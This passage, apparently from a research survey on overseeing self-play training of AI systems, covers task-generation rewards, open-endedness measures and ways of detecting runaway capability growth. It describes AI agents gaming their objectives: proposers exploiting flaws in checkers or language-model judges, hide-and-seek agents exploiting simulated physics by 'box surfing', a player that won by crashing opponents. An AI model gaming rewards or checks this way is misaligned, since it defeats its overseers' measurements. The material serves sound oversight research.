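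Bailey and colleagues' method, self-guided self-play, adds a target theorem for the proposer and a third role, the Guide. The proposer sees a theorem that the solver has not yet proved and has to write a simpler, related one. The Guide scores the new theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is the product of this score and the difficulty reward, so the proposer gets little for a messy theorem even if it has the right difficulty. All three roles start from the same seven-billion-parameter model, and the Guide does not change during the run.

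The system tried to prove 3,323 target theorems. Based on a fitted curve, it would eventually prove an estimated 67.1 per cent of them with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it. The gain is modest, since leaving out some of the data moved the estimate by up to 1.1 points. But the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training, and the theorems it generated kept a normal length and form. After 6.3 million proof attempts, the small model had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model could with four attempts at each.

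Showing the proposer the target theorems mattered more than the Guide. Without either, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets, although the proposer still wrote many theorems of useful difficulty. Removing only the Guide gave the solver far more solvable theorems to train on, but it proved fewer targets. The number of usable tasks is therefore a poor measure of their quality.

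The researchers also had to rewrite the Guide's instructions themselves, after reading the theorems from a long trial and noting what was wrong with them. They expect that harder problems would need a Guide that learns during the run. But an overseer would also have to check a learning Guide, because it could learn to reward the wrong things too.

### Keeping the questions varied

Mishra measured repetition by sorting questions into 128 groups of similar meaning. Questions from the untrained model fell into 89 of the groups. After training with R-Zero, they fell into 65, and the ten largest groups held 79.5 per cent of them, up from 61.2 per cent. One group, made up almost entirely of the polynomial problems, held over a third of the questions.

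Mishra's remedy, Prism, raises the reward for questions from neglected groups. It multiplies the difficulty reward by

1 + 5e^(−n/n̄)

where n is a running count of questions in the group and n̄ is the average count over all groups. The multiplier is 6 for a group with no questions, 2.8 for an average one and close to 1 for one with five times the average. Questions outside the accepted range of difficulty earn nothing, however rare their topic.

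Prism's questions covered 107 groups. Among six methods that started from the same four-billion-parameter model, Prism scored highest on six of seven mathematics tests. On the test that Mishra used to study Prism's parts separately, accuracy rose from 79.6 to 81.0 per cent, or about seven more correct answers out of 500. Changing the 5 in the formula to 1 or 8 put the score below R-Zero's. The evidence that Prism broadens the questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that breadth improves the solver. Mishra may still have overstated the variety somewhat by measuring it with the same groups that Prism rewards.

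The choice of measure matters because repetition can set in early and go unnoticed. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), nearly all the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds, for models with four and eight billion parameters. Two measures of variety, one based on shared wording, stayed flat throughout, so an overseer who relied on them would have missed the change. Waiting several rounds before checking would have been too late to prevent it.

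*Questioning the Questions* (2026) has the model judge whether each question is valid and whether it rephrases an earlier one, and uses both judgments in the proposer's reward. This could catch repeats that a comparison of wording misses. But the same model writes and judges the questions, so the judge misses the same flaws as the proposer.

### Better rewards for agreement

Other researchers have tried to make voting itself more reliable. *Dual Consensus* (2026) holds two rounds of voting and combines the results using the harmonic mean, which stays low if either result is low. An answer with 90 per cent support in one round and 10 per cent in the other scores 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. *Co-rewarding* (2025) looks for agreement across different wordings of a question, and *Co-RL* takes the labels from other models.

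These changes make it harder for an accidental majority to dominate training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, points out that refinements of voting still base the reward on the model's own answers. Using labels from other models reduces this dependence, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

In Ding's work, a bonus for varied answers stopped the small network from giving one answer to everything, but it left the cause of the instability in place. The instability then appeared as another pattern shared across problems, and the network still lost accuracy.

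A better reward and a gate serve different purposes, so a run can use both. If it can use only one, the ungated coding runs are evidence for choosing the gate, because they failed even with a correct answer key.

### Larger models and tasks without a checker

Pu and colleagues tested only one model, with four billion parameters, but related failures have occurred at other sizes. *Co-rewarding* reports sharp declines under majority voting in three models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and proposers of two sizes narrowed their questions in the vocabulary experiments. None of these models is near the current frontier.

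In Ding's simplest model, a solver that starts out confident does not collapse, which might favour stronger models, but confidence preserves wrong answers as well as right ones. A stronger proposer might take longer to run out of tasks, but it might also find flaws in a gate that a small model would never find. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) recommends checking gains from self-generated rewards across different models, and the same advice should apply to gates. It is reasonable to expect that a large model also needs a gate, but not that the gate used for a small model will be good enough, even if it worked there.

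No program can run a task twice and compare the outputs when the task is to write an essay, give advice or propose a scientific hypothesis. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, find that most self-play research stays in areas where a program can check the answers. In other areas, the obvious way to screen tasks is to use another language model as a judge.

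Nine such judges were tested on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. Without written marking criteria, their average accuracy ranged from 36 to 54 per cent, which is no better than guessing between two options. With criteria, it ranged from 64 to 84 per cent. These errors don't translate directly into a leak rate, since the examples were chosen to be difficult and the judges compared answers instead of filtering tasks. But training would also reward a proposer for finding whatever misleads the judge. If a judge admitted invalid tasks as often as the weakest judges erred with criteria, 36 per cent of the time, the leak would be close to the level at which in-domain accuracy collapsed in the coding experiment.

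Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful, pointing out that people learn from problems they set themselves despite checking their own answers imperfectly. They suggest that perfect checking may not be necessary. They may be right, but a person who practises alone can usually consult a book or a teacher now and then. The nearest equivalent in a training run is for people to mark a random sample of the admitted tasks and answers at regular intervals. Without such a sample, nobody can calculate the gap between reward and accuracy, which was the first measure to change when the gate began to let bad tasks through.

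## Measuring open-endedness

A self-play run can avoid faulty tasks and still almost run out of new ones, as Pu and colleagues' runs with a strict gate did, so an overseer needs a way to tell whether a run is still producing anything new. Most of the proposed measures come from artificial life, a field that builds simulations of evolving organisms. Researchers call a system open-ended if it keeps producing new forms, as evolution on Earth has for billions of years. The simulations tend to stop doing so after a while.

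Researchers don't agree on what open-endedness is. *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) roughly defines it as "the ability to continuously produce novelty and/or complexity". The "and/or" leaves open whether both are required. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) reports that some researchers think continual novelty is enough, while others also require complexity to grow without a fixed limit.

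### Chance and ceilings

Novelty by itself is easy to produce. There are about 10^30 different strings of 100 bits, so a program that flips bits at random can keep producing new strings for longer than anyone will run it. A useful measure of open-endedness has to exclude this kind of change, because nothing in the run has adapted to anything.

A measure of open-endedness also has to detect a slow approach to a ceiling, which is harder. In the invented example below, two runs each produce 40 useful new designs by the first check. In run A, each later check finds 80 per cent as many new designs as the one before. In run B, check n finds 40/√n new designs.

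| Total after check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 40 | 72 | 98 | 118 | 134 | 199 |
| Run B | 40 | 68 | 91 | 111 | 129 | 346 |

Run A can never pass 200 and run B has no limit, but after five checks both are slowing down and run A is ahead. A finite record can't prove that a run will continue, though it can show that the run has not stopped yet.

### Activity statistics and the neutral shadow

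In the early 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed evolutionary activity statistics, which rest on the idea that useful features tend to last. The procedure goes like this:

1. Choose the components to track, such as whole designs or single genes.
2. In every generation, add one to the counter of each component that is present. The running total is that component's activity.
3. Run a neutral "shadow" alongside the real run, with the same number of births, deaths and mutations at the same times. The program picks the parents and the dead at random, so nothing in the shadow lasts because it is useful.
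4. Find a level of activity that components in the shadow rarely reach, and count the components in the real run that pass it.

Suppose 1 per cent of the shadow's components last more than 30 generations. If 400 components arise in the real run and 12 of them last that long, we would expect about four to do so by chance. The other eight are evidence of adaptation, although we can't tell from the counters which eight.

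Total activity can mislead, because a champion that nobody ever replaces gains a point every generation while nothing new happens. Bedau and Packard's approach therefore also tracks new activity, the rate at which components cross the threshold for the first time. They and their co-workers sorted systems by whether adaptive activity was absent, bounded or unbounded. The fossil record counted as unbounded, but the artificial systems they tested did not.

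Cartlidge and Bullock's rock-paper-scissors run without selection worked much like a shadow, since it showed what drift alone would produce. Over a long run, a shadow diverges so far from the real population that it becomes a poor comparison. One remedy is to reset it to a copy of the real population at regular intervals. Language-model training has no births and deaths to randomise, so the nearest equivalent is a control run that shuffles the rewards among the solver's answers. This control roughly doubles the compute needed, unless it runs only for short stretches.

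López-Díaz and colleagues object that researchers must choose the components in advance and that the choice is arbitrary. A component can also acquire a new function, or lose its old one, while its counter keeps rising. A useless gene can build up activity when it sits next to a useful one, because offspring inherit the two together.

### The MODES toolbox on a small record

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox*, filter out noise by descent. An individual counts only if it still has living descendants after a chosen number of generations, which removes the many mutants that appear and quickly die out. The descendants need not have the same design as their ancestor. The researchers then reduce each remaining design to its working parts, by disabling one part at a time and checking whether fitness falls. From the result they calculate four quantities:

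- **Change** is the number of designs that were not in the filtered set at the previous check.
- **Novelty** is the number that have never been in the filtered set before.
- **Complexity** is the number of working parts in the most complex design.
- **Ecology** is the variety of the filtered population, measured by the Shannon entropy −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share that has design i.

The following record is invented and uses a filter of 100 generations. Design A has 3 working parts, B has 4, E has 6 and H has 7.

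| Generation | Designs present | Left after the filter | Change | Novelty | Complexity | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A, B, C, D | A 50%, B 50% | | | 4 | 1.00 |
| 200 | A, B, E, F, G | B 75%, E 25% | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.81 |
| 300 | B, E, H, J, K | E 50%, H 50% | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1.00 |
| 400 | A, B, L, M, N | A 50%, B 50% | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 500 | E, H, O, P, Q | E 75%, H 25% | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0.81 |

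Without the filter, every check from generation 200 onwards finds three new designs, so the run appears to produce new designs at a constant rate. With the filter, novelty falls to zero after generation 300. Change doubles at the same point because the population has begun to cycle back to old designs, so an overseer who plotted only change would wrongly conclude that the run was speeding up.

The filter also delays the results. Nobody can fill in the row for generation 500 until generation 600. A longer filter removes more noise but lengthens the delay.

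Disabling parts one at a time can also mislead, because if two parts back each other up, removing either does no harm and both appear useless. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria, 2024) reports a related problem with simulated organisms whose cells run small programs. The researchers removed instructions that seemed to make no difference to behaviour, but 21 of the stripped-down programs were significantly less fit than the originals. They suspect that their test was too short or covered too small an area for some instructions to matter.

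López-Díaz and colleagues also argue that MODES suits only certain systems, and that some of its metrics make sense only in Avida, a platform for evolving self-copying programs. That seems too strong, since Moreno and colleagues used a closely related complexity metric outside Avida. Such a metric is harder to apply to neural networks, because a language model has billions of parameters and disabling any one usually changes very little.

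### Counting challenges created and solved

POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, is an algorithm that invents obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. It makes new courses by altering old ones, rejects any that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and keeps the most novel of the rest. It also tests walkers on one another's courses and moves them to courses where they do better.

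*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) changed how the program judges whether a course is novel. The original version compared hand-picked features, such as the height of stumps. The new version ranks all the walkers by how well they do on a course, and treats the course as novel if the ranking is unusual. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first on a course with high stumps. Because this method doesn't rely on features of the obstacles, it could work in other domains. Producing equally varied and difficult courses took about 82 per cent more computation than with the hand-picked features.

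To measure open-endedness, they keep a running total of novel environments created and solved. A course adds one to the total if it meets two conditions:

- when the program creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far in the run, including archived ones;
- some walker eventually solves it.

The first condition prevents the run from getting credit for courses that an old walker could already cross. The second excludes impossible courses.

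The total for the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, because its few types of obstacle allowed only limited variation. Enhanced POET, which generated terrain much more flexibly, kept adding courses almost linearly through 60,000 iterations, slowing slightly after 30,000. Each curve is the median of five runs. The two totals were similar at first, so it was not possible to tell from the early figures that the original POET would soon level off.

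Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which need more training before the program can create the next ones. They still expect the total to level off eventually, because a walker can physically cross only a limited number of courses.

The total doesn't measure how difficult the courses are, so they tested that separately. They took an early, a middle and a late course from each of five runs and tried to solve all fifteen by training directly on them, with as much computing as POET had used. They also tried starting on flat ground and gradually making the terrain harder. Both approaches did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late courses, which is good evidence that POET had not just been adding easy variations.

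The measure is still subjective because it depends on the run's own walkers. If they are poor, ordinary courses count as novel as long as one walker eventually gets across. In a proposer-solver loop, an overseer could keep a similar total by counting only tasks that no saved solver can do reliably but a later one can. This would exclude rewordings of problems an earlier solver had mastered, such as many of the questions that appear when self-play loses variety, but it could still count tasks that exploit a flaw in the checker.

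### Harder to predict, but learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose a definition that applies to any system that produces a sequence of things, whether organisms, Go strategies or research papers. It involves an observer who watches the products appear and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's loss, which measures how wrong the prediction of product T is after seeing the first t products, and let E be the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

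- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition means that if the observer stops learning at some point, there will always be a harder product to predict further on. The second means that seeing more of the history always helps. A table of invented losses makes both visible:

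| Products seen | Loss on product 5 | Loss on product 6 | Loss on product 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Losses rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

The two conditions rule out different kinds of noise. If a television shows uniform random static, the observer gradually learns the distribution, and after that nothing is new on average. If somebody keeps changing the channel and each one shows an unrelated random distribution, each may be a surprise, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next. Cycling also fails, because an observer who has watched one full cycle can predict the next.

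Losses that rise more and more slowly towards a ceiling still satisfy the novelty condition. For example, losses of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on keep rising forever but never reach 1. An overseer would therefore have to look at the size of the increases as well as their direction. The learnability condition is too strict for real data, since it fails if adding a single product to the history doesn't improve predictions. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version in which a longer history only has to be unlikely to make predictions worse.

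They also give a version based on compression, which they conjecture is equivalent under suitable conditions. In this version, a system is novel if its later products take more bits to describe given a fixed history, and learnable if a longer history reduces the number of bits needed.

An overseer could apply the definition to a proposer-solver run by saving the tasks in batches, training a small predictive model on the first t batches for each t, and measuring its loss on each later batch. Fifty batches give 1,225 pairs of a value of t and a later batch, which can be laid out in a triangle much like a CIAO plot. Hughes and colleagues mention three other methods: asking people to judge novelty and learnability, using a language model as the judge, and fitting a model that updates as each product arrives.

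### Which observer

A system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. It is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs both new and instructive. It isn't open-ended for a mouse, which can't learn anything from the designs, or for an alien with vast knowledge of the subject, who finds nothing new in them.

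AlphaGo is a more realistic example. During training, it kept producing strategies that surprised expert players, who could improve by studying them. None of these strategies would be new to an oracle that knew perfect play. AlphaGo would surprise an average player earlier in its training than it would surprise an expert, but at some point the average player would no longer understand its moves well enough to learn from them.

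Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long it is observed. AdA, an agent that trains on a space of 25 billion task variants in simulated three-dimensional worlds, produced new abilities for about a month before novelty began to level off, so Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended. They argue that a language model trained on fixed data is not open-ended to an observer who can model that data, although it may seem so to a person, who can't remember enough of it.

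An overseer should therefore specify the observer and the loss before looking at the run. Hughes and colleagues insist on fixing the loss in advance, because an observer who chose it afterwards could find almost anything open-ended.

Novelty and learnability also need separate plots, because a single combined score would fall if either disappeared. A run that loses novelty has probably stalled or begun to cycle, and may need new opponents or tasks. A run that loses learnability may still be improving in ways that the observer can no longer follow, and may need to stop until people understand it. Replacing the human observer with a stronger AI would keep the score up for longer, but it would hide the point at which people could no longer follow the run.

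A run could score perfectly on both and still miss something worth learning. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a simple strategy that beat superhuman Go programs.

### When the measures disagree

In *TerraLingua* (2026), language models control the inhabitants of a small simulated world, who must find food, can have offspring and die after at most 100 time steps. The inhabitants can write notes, which others can read, edit and pass on after the author's death. Because the models' parameters never change, knowledge can build up only in these notes. A separate language model scores each note from 0 to 5 for novelty compared with all earlier notes in the same run. The researchers measured complexity by combining four features of the text: vocabulary, sentence structure, compressibility and how hard it is for a language model to predict. They ran each set of conditions five times.

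| Condition | Notes scored as highly novel | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, free notes | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Plentiful food and a longer memory | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Writing a note costs energy | 0.98% | 0.60 |
| Nobody can read existing notes | 0.12% | 0.60 |

The two conditions with the most novelty had simpler notes than the standard one. When food was plentiful, the longest chain of notes that each built on an earlier one averaged 102 notes, compared with 175 in the standard condition. *TerraLingua* concludes that the extra novelty was mostly noise and that novelty alone can't establish open-endedness.

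The general conclusion is right, but the comparison also reflects how long the populations survived. Early notes have few predecessors, so they score well easily, and a note reading "Hello, I'm alive!" at step 0 received a 5. Populations with plentiful food lasted 419 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the standard condition, so a larger share of their notes were early. Longer runs also have more time to build long chains, and per time step the chains grew faster with plentiful food. The condition whose instructions encouraged creativity produced the highest complexity, 0.73, but its populations died out after 108 steps on average. A fair comparison would score every condition over the same number of steps or notes.

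Growth in complexity can also be a misleading measure of open-endedness. The Linguistic Prediction Game, a coevolutionary system that mixes cooperation and competition, had shown signs of open-ended growth in complexity. When researchers applied the MODES metrics and pruned away everything that made no adaptive difference, they found that the complex genetic material could be largely useless. They compared it to what biologists call spandrels, features that arise as by-products of something else. With a new selection method on a related prediction task, however, some set-ups produced strong growth in complexity that was adaptive and so survived pruning.

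Evolutionary progress can also make organisms simpler. Moreno and colleagues identified ten body plans in one population that evolved over 101 periods of three hours each. When one new body plan appeared, the number of instructions that mattered for fitness dropped from more than 30 to fewer than 10. A later organism with that body plan still significantly outcompeted the population from the previous period in every setting they tried. Another new body plan did worse than its predecessors in every setting. They picked this population out of 40 for its unusual shape, so the study can't show how often novelty, complexity and fitness diverge.

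Some measures respond to features of the simulation itself. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, study patterns that copy themselves on a grid, and use a pattern's size to measure its complexity. When they gave the patterns more space, some runs shifted to a state dominated by very large patterns. This happened partly because the program chose competitors by picking occupied cells at random, so a pattern of 100 cells was ten times as likely to enter a contest as a pattern of 10. Anyone who tracked only size could have mistaken the shift for a burst of innovation.

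Measures of open-endedness can also be hard to interpret. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (Lorantos and Spector, 2025) describes evolving lifelike moving patterns with a method meant to encourage exploration. Variety rose by 0.9 per cent, and complexity, measured by compressed file size, fell by 1.1 per cent. Lorantos and Spector took the fall as a sign of more modular structure. They may be correct, but if a rise in complexity would also have counted as success, the measurement can't test whether the method works.

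López-Díaz and colleagues propose a score that is zero for both pure noise and a system stuck in one repeating pattern. It rises when the system keeps moving between several long-lasting cycles. The score may suit the gene networks they have in mind, and they present it as a measure of only one aspect of open-endedness. In competitive training, however, moving between cycles could just be a population returning to its old strategies.

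### Can a system outgrow its measure?

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue that no fixed measure can capture open-endedness. Measuring a system requires a model of it, which specifies what to count and which properties can vary. An open-ended system will eventually do something the model doesn't include, so the measure won't detect it.

Banzhaf and colleagues' classification of novelty, which Lorantos and Spector summarise, makes the argument more precise by distinguishing variation within a model, innovation that changes the model, and changes to the meta-model, which is the set of concepts from which people build models. Researchers can prepare to count the first kind, but the other two require them to revise what they are counting. If Nolfi and Floreano's robots had begun to signal to one another, for instance, a plot of their speed and distance would not have included the signals.

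Stepney and Hickinbotham conclude that researchers should focus on the mechanisms that produce open-endedness. Their example is a simulated chemistry in which self-copying molecules evolve defences against parasites. They started with general measures and then designed more specific ones for the innovations they noticed. In an earlier talk, *Modelling and measuring open-endedness*, Stepney (2021) expanded the concept of open-endedness by applying a simple model of open-endedness to the concept itself.

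There is a related dispute over checklists of requirements for open-ended evolution. Taylor (2020) recounts in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* that Hintze presented a simple evolving system and claimed it met every proposed requirement. Hintze concluded that the field should focus on defining complexity and diversity properly. One could equally conclude that the requirements were too weak, because if a simple program can pass every test and few people find the result impressive, the tests have probably left something out.

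Hughes and colleagues reply that measurement is possible if the observer is outside the system and keeps learning. Their observer doesn't need a list of possible innovations, because anything unpredictable raises its prediction loss. They add that "reasonable" observers might eventually agree, if their predictions all approach those of Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weighs every computable explanation of the data. No computer can run it exactly, so the argument is little help in practice.

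The reply answers only part of the objection, because somebody still has to choose the loss, which determines which features count. If the loss covers only whether a program's output is correct, it won't reflect that the programs have started to contact other computers. If it covers every character, it will reflect this change, but trivial changes in wording will count too.

Other researchers use measures that change with the run. Enhanced POET compares courses by how they rank the walkers, so new walkers can reveal differences that nobody specified, but the measure then depends on what the run itself produces. In *TerraLingua*, a language model describes events in ordinary words, which can cover things that no formula anticipated. But the researchers fixed its categories and rating scales after some trial runs, so it could still miss new kinds of behaviour.

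Stepney and Hickinbotham are right that no measure will work forever. But an overseer wants to know whether a run of limited length is still producing anything new, and a fixed measure can be good enough for that, as it was when the count for the original POET levelled off. Their argument is a reason not to treat a flat score as proof that a run has stalled, but a much weaker reason to ignore a rising score. The practical answer is to have people regularly read a random sample of new tasks and solutions, and to add a measure when they find something the existing ones don't cover. The old measures should continue, since a series whose definition changes halfway can't show a trend. Fixed reference tests also cover only what somebody thought of in advance.

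### Why the score says little about safety

None of these measures distinguishes useful products from harmful ones. The evolved player that won at five-in-a-row by crashing its opponents had found a novel, effective strategy that others could have learned. A run that discovers ways to break into computers could score as highly as one that discovers proofs. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe a tension between control and creativity in this kind of search. Hughes and colleagues define novelty as a form of unpredictability, so a high score means that current observations predict some later products poorly. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this to argue that judging an early product safe doesn't show that later ones are safe.

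A high score can be desirable, for example in a system built for mathematical discovery. The learnability condition also requires that the observer can still learn from what the system produces, which helps somewhat with oversight if the observer is a person.

A low novelty score is no more reassuring. If a run gets steadily better at exploiting one type of software flaw, each exploit may look much like the last. The run would then score close to zero for novelty while becoming more dangerous with every update.

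## Detecting runaway capability growth

Training scores would not reveal such a run either. Most self-play methods are designed to keep win rates or solve rates near a target, so the scores look the same whether both sides have stopped learning or are improving very fast.

Runaway growth is capability growth that outpaces the overseer's tests and decisions. It doesn't have to continue forever or reach any particular level. To detect it, the overseer needs a measurement that stays fixed throughout the run, but the faster capabilities grow, the sooner a fixed measurement stops being useful.

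### How long a frozen opponent stays useful

Suppose two sides each gain 200 Elo points a week. The overseer saves a version from week 0 and plays each later version against it. A 400-point Elo lead means odds of ten to one, which gives the following results. The last column ignores draws.

| Week | Lead over week 0 | Score against current opponent | Expected score against week 0 | Expected losses to week 0 in 400 games |
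|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 200 |
| 1 | 200 | 50% | 76% | 96 |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 91% | 36 |
| 3 | 600 | 50% | 97% | 12 |
| 4 | 800 | 50% | 99% | 4 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 50% | 99.7% | 1 |

After week 4, games against the frozen opponent reveal almost nothing about further growth. In a batch of 400 games in week 5, the newest version would lose 1.3 on average if growth stayed the same, 0.4 if it doubled, and 2.2 if it halved. These differences are too small to detect from one batch. The win rate also flattens as it nears 100 per cent, so a run that is still improving at full speed looks as if it is approaching a limit.

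The loss of precision follows from the Elo formula. If a version wins a share p of n games, the standard error of its estimated lead is about

174 / √(n p(1 − p)) points

With 400 games, the standard error of the estimated Elo gap between two players is 17 points if they are evenly matched, 30 points if one wins 91 per cent of games and 88 points if one wins 99 per cent. At 99 per cent, the overseer would need about 25 times as many games to match the precision of an even contest.

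The overseer has to replace the opponent when it stops being informative. A reasonable cut-off is when the run scores 90 per cent against it, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 9, or 382 points. If the run gains g points a week, an opponent frozen at the run's current strength lasts 382/g weeks, or just under two weeks at 200 points a week. An opponent that beats the current version 90 per cent of the time would last twice as long, but the overseer can't get one from the run's own saved versions.

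The overseer needs g to set the schedule, but g is also what the overseer is trying to measure. A schedule based on last month's growth will fail if growth speeds up, so the overseer should use the fastest growth it considers plausible. If the rate could double to 400 points a week between checks, the overseer needs to replace the opponent about every week.

Frozen opponents take no time to prepare, but a new set of problems might take four weeks to write and check. In that time the run would gain 800 points at the current rate, or 1,600 at double the rate. A solver that had gained 1,600 points would solve 99 per cent of the problems pitched at a gain of 800, so the set needs to cover a range of levels. A set spread evenly over 2,000 points would last about ten weeks at the current rate. However, each problem is informative only while the solver's chance of success is between 10 and 90 per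 cent, a range of about 760 points, so fewer than 40 per cent of the problems would be useful at any one time.

Each new opponent measures only the gains made since the overseer froze it. The sum of these gains can keep rising even when the run is going in circles. The three-step loop, for example, added up to a gain of 722 points although it ended with the same player it started with. The overseer should therefore still test the run against old opponents occasionally, even after the run has surpassed them, and should take some new opponents from outside the run.

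### Worn-out tests of language models

Public benchmarks for language models become less useful in the same way. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 per cent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2 per cent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, no model can legitimately score much above 93 per cent.

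MMLU scores nearly stopped rising after 2023, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that, over roughly the same period, the best score on an index combining many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast as in the two years before. The index uses item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this puts old and new tests on a common scale even when no model has taken all of them. An overseer who keeps replacing tests could use the same method to put the results on one scale, if some saved versions of the model take both the old test and the new one.

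Estimates of a model's capability also become less precise when models can complete nearly all the tasks in a test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2026, Cotra put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95 per cent interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because models had nearly exhausted METR's set of tasks. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the interval covers nearly 15 months of progress.

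METR's updated results, published in November, include much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks are open-ended. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers judged none of them useful. Tasks like this may take longer to saturate, but people have to score them, which is a problem for anyone who needs results every week.

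The choice of scale also affects whether growth appears to speed up. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long 228 tasks take people with how hard they were for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the AI systems. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant rate would seem to speed up within the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down after it.

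### Hide-and-seek and the long quiet period

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment illustrates how much agents can learn without it showing in their reward. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither side was rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers could not move and neither side scored.

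The agents went through six phases:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. After another 10 million, hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
5. After about 380 million games in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
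6. Hiders locked every box before they built their shelter.

Agents exploited the simulated physics by riding on boxes, which the researchers called box surfing. An agent could move itself whether or not it was on the ground, and if it held on to the box underneath it, the box moved too. The researchers had prevented a different exploit in advance by deducting 10 points from agents that went too far outside the play area.

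Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth phase to be the last. The next new strategy, an exploit, took another 270 million games to appear, about 70 per cent of all the games played by then. Their standard model reached the fourth phase after 132 million games and 34 hours, so at the same speed the wait for the exploit would have lasted almost three days. An overseer who stopped looking after two days without a new strategy would have missed it. Someone who reviewed the training only once a week could also have missed the first four phases entirely.

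The rewards were a poor guide to these changes. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock all the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to do it. Simple measures of how far objects moved and how many the agents locked were more useful, but box surfing increased box movement only slightly, so somebody had to watch the games to see what the seekers were doing.

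Since nobody could watch everything in a larger world, the researchers proposed transfer tests. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on separate tasks that involved remembering hidden objects, navigating and building things, then compared them with agents that had no earlier training and agents that had been rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster or finished better on some tasks, but the differences were "not drastic". The researchers concluded that the skills were tangled together and hard to reuse.

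Transfer tests can therefore show that learning has spread, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. The agents could plainly move boxes and ramps effectively in their own game. Language models are easier to test because they can attempt an unfamiliar task without further training. When *Absolute Zero* trained a model only on code, its average score in mathematics rose by 15 points, which nobody could have predicted from the solve rate on coding tasks. However, somebody still has to choose the untrained tasks, and they may leave out the skill that is growing.

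### Testing for specific dangers

An overseer can also test directly for the abilities that would do the most damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers name dangerous capabilities in advance, such as the ability to help someone with basic training build a biological weapon. In one type of test, novices attempt simulated versions of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate.

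These tests come closest to measuring the harm itself, but they are slow and imprecise. Suppose 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 12 of 40 succeed with it. The model appears to add 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 37. Recruiting and testing 80 people could also take so long that the model in training surpasses the version they are testing. And the tests cover only capabilities that someone thought to list in advance, which nobody would have done for box surfing.

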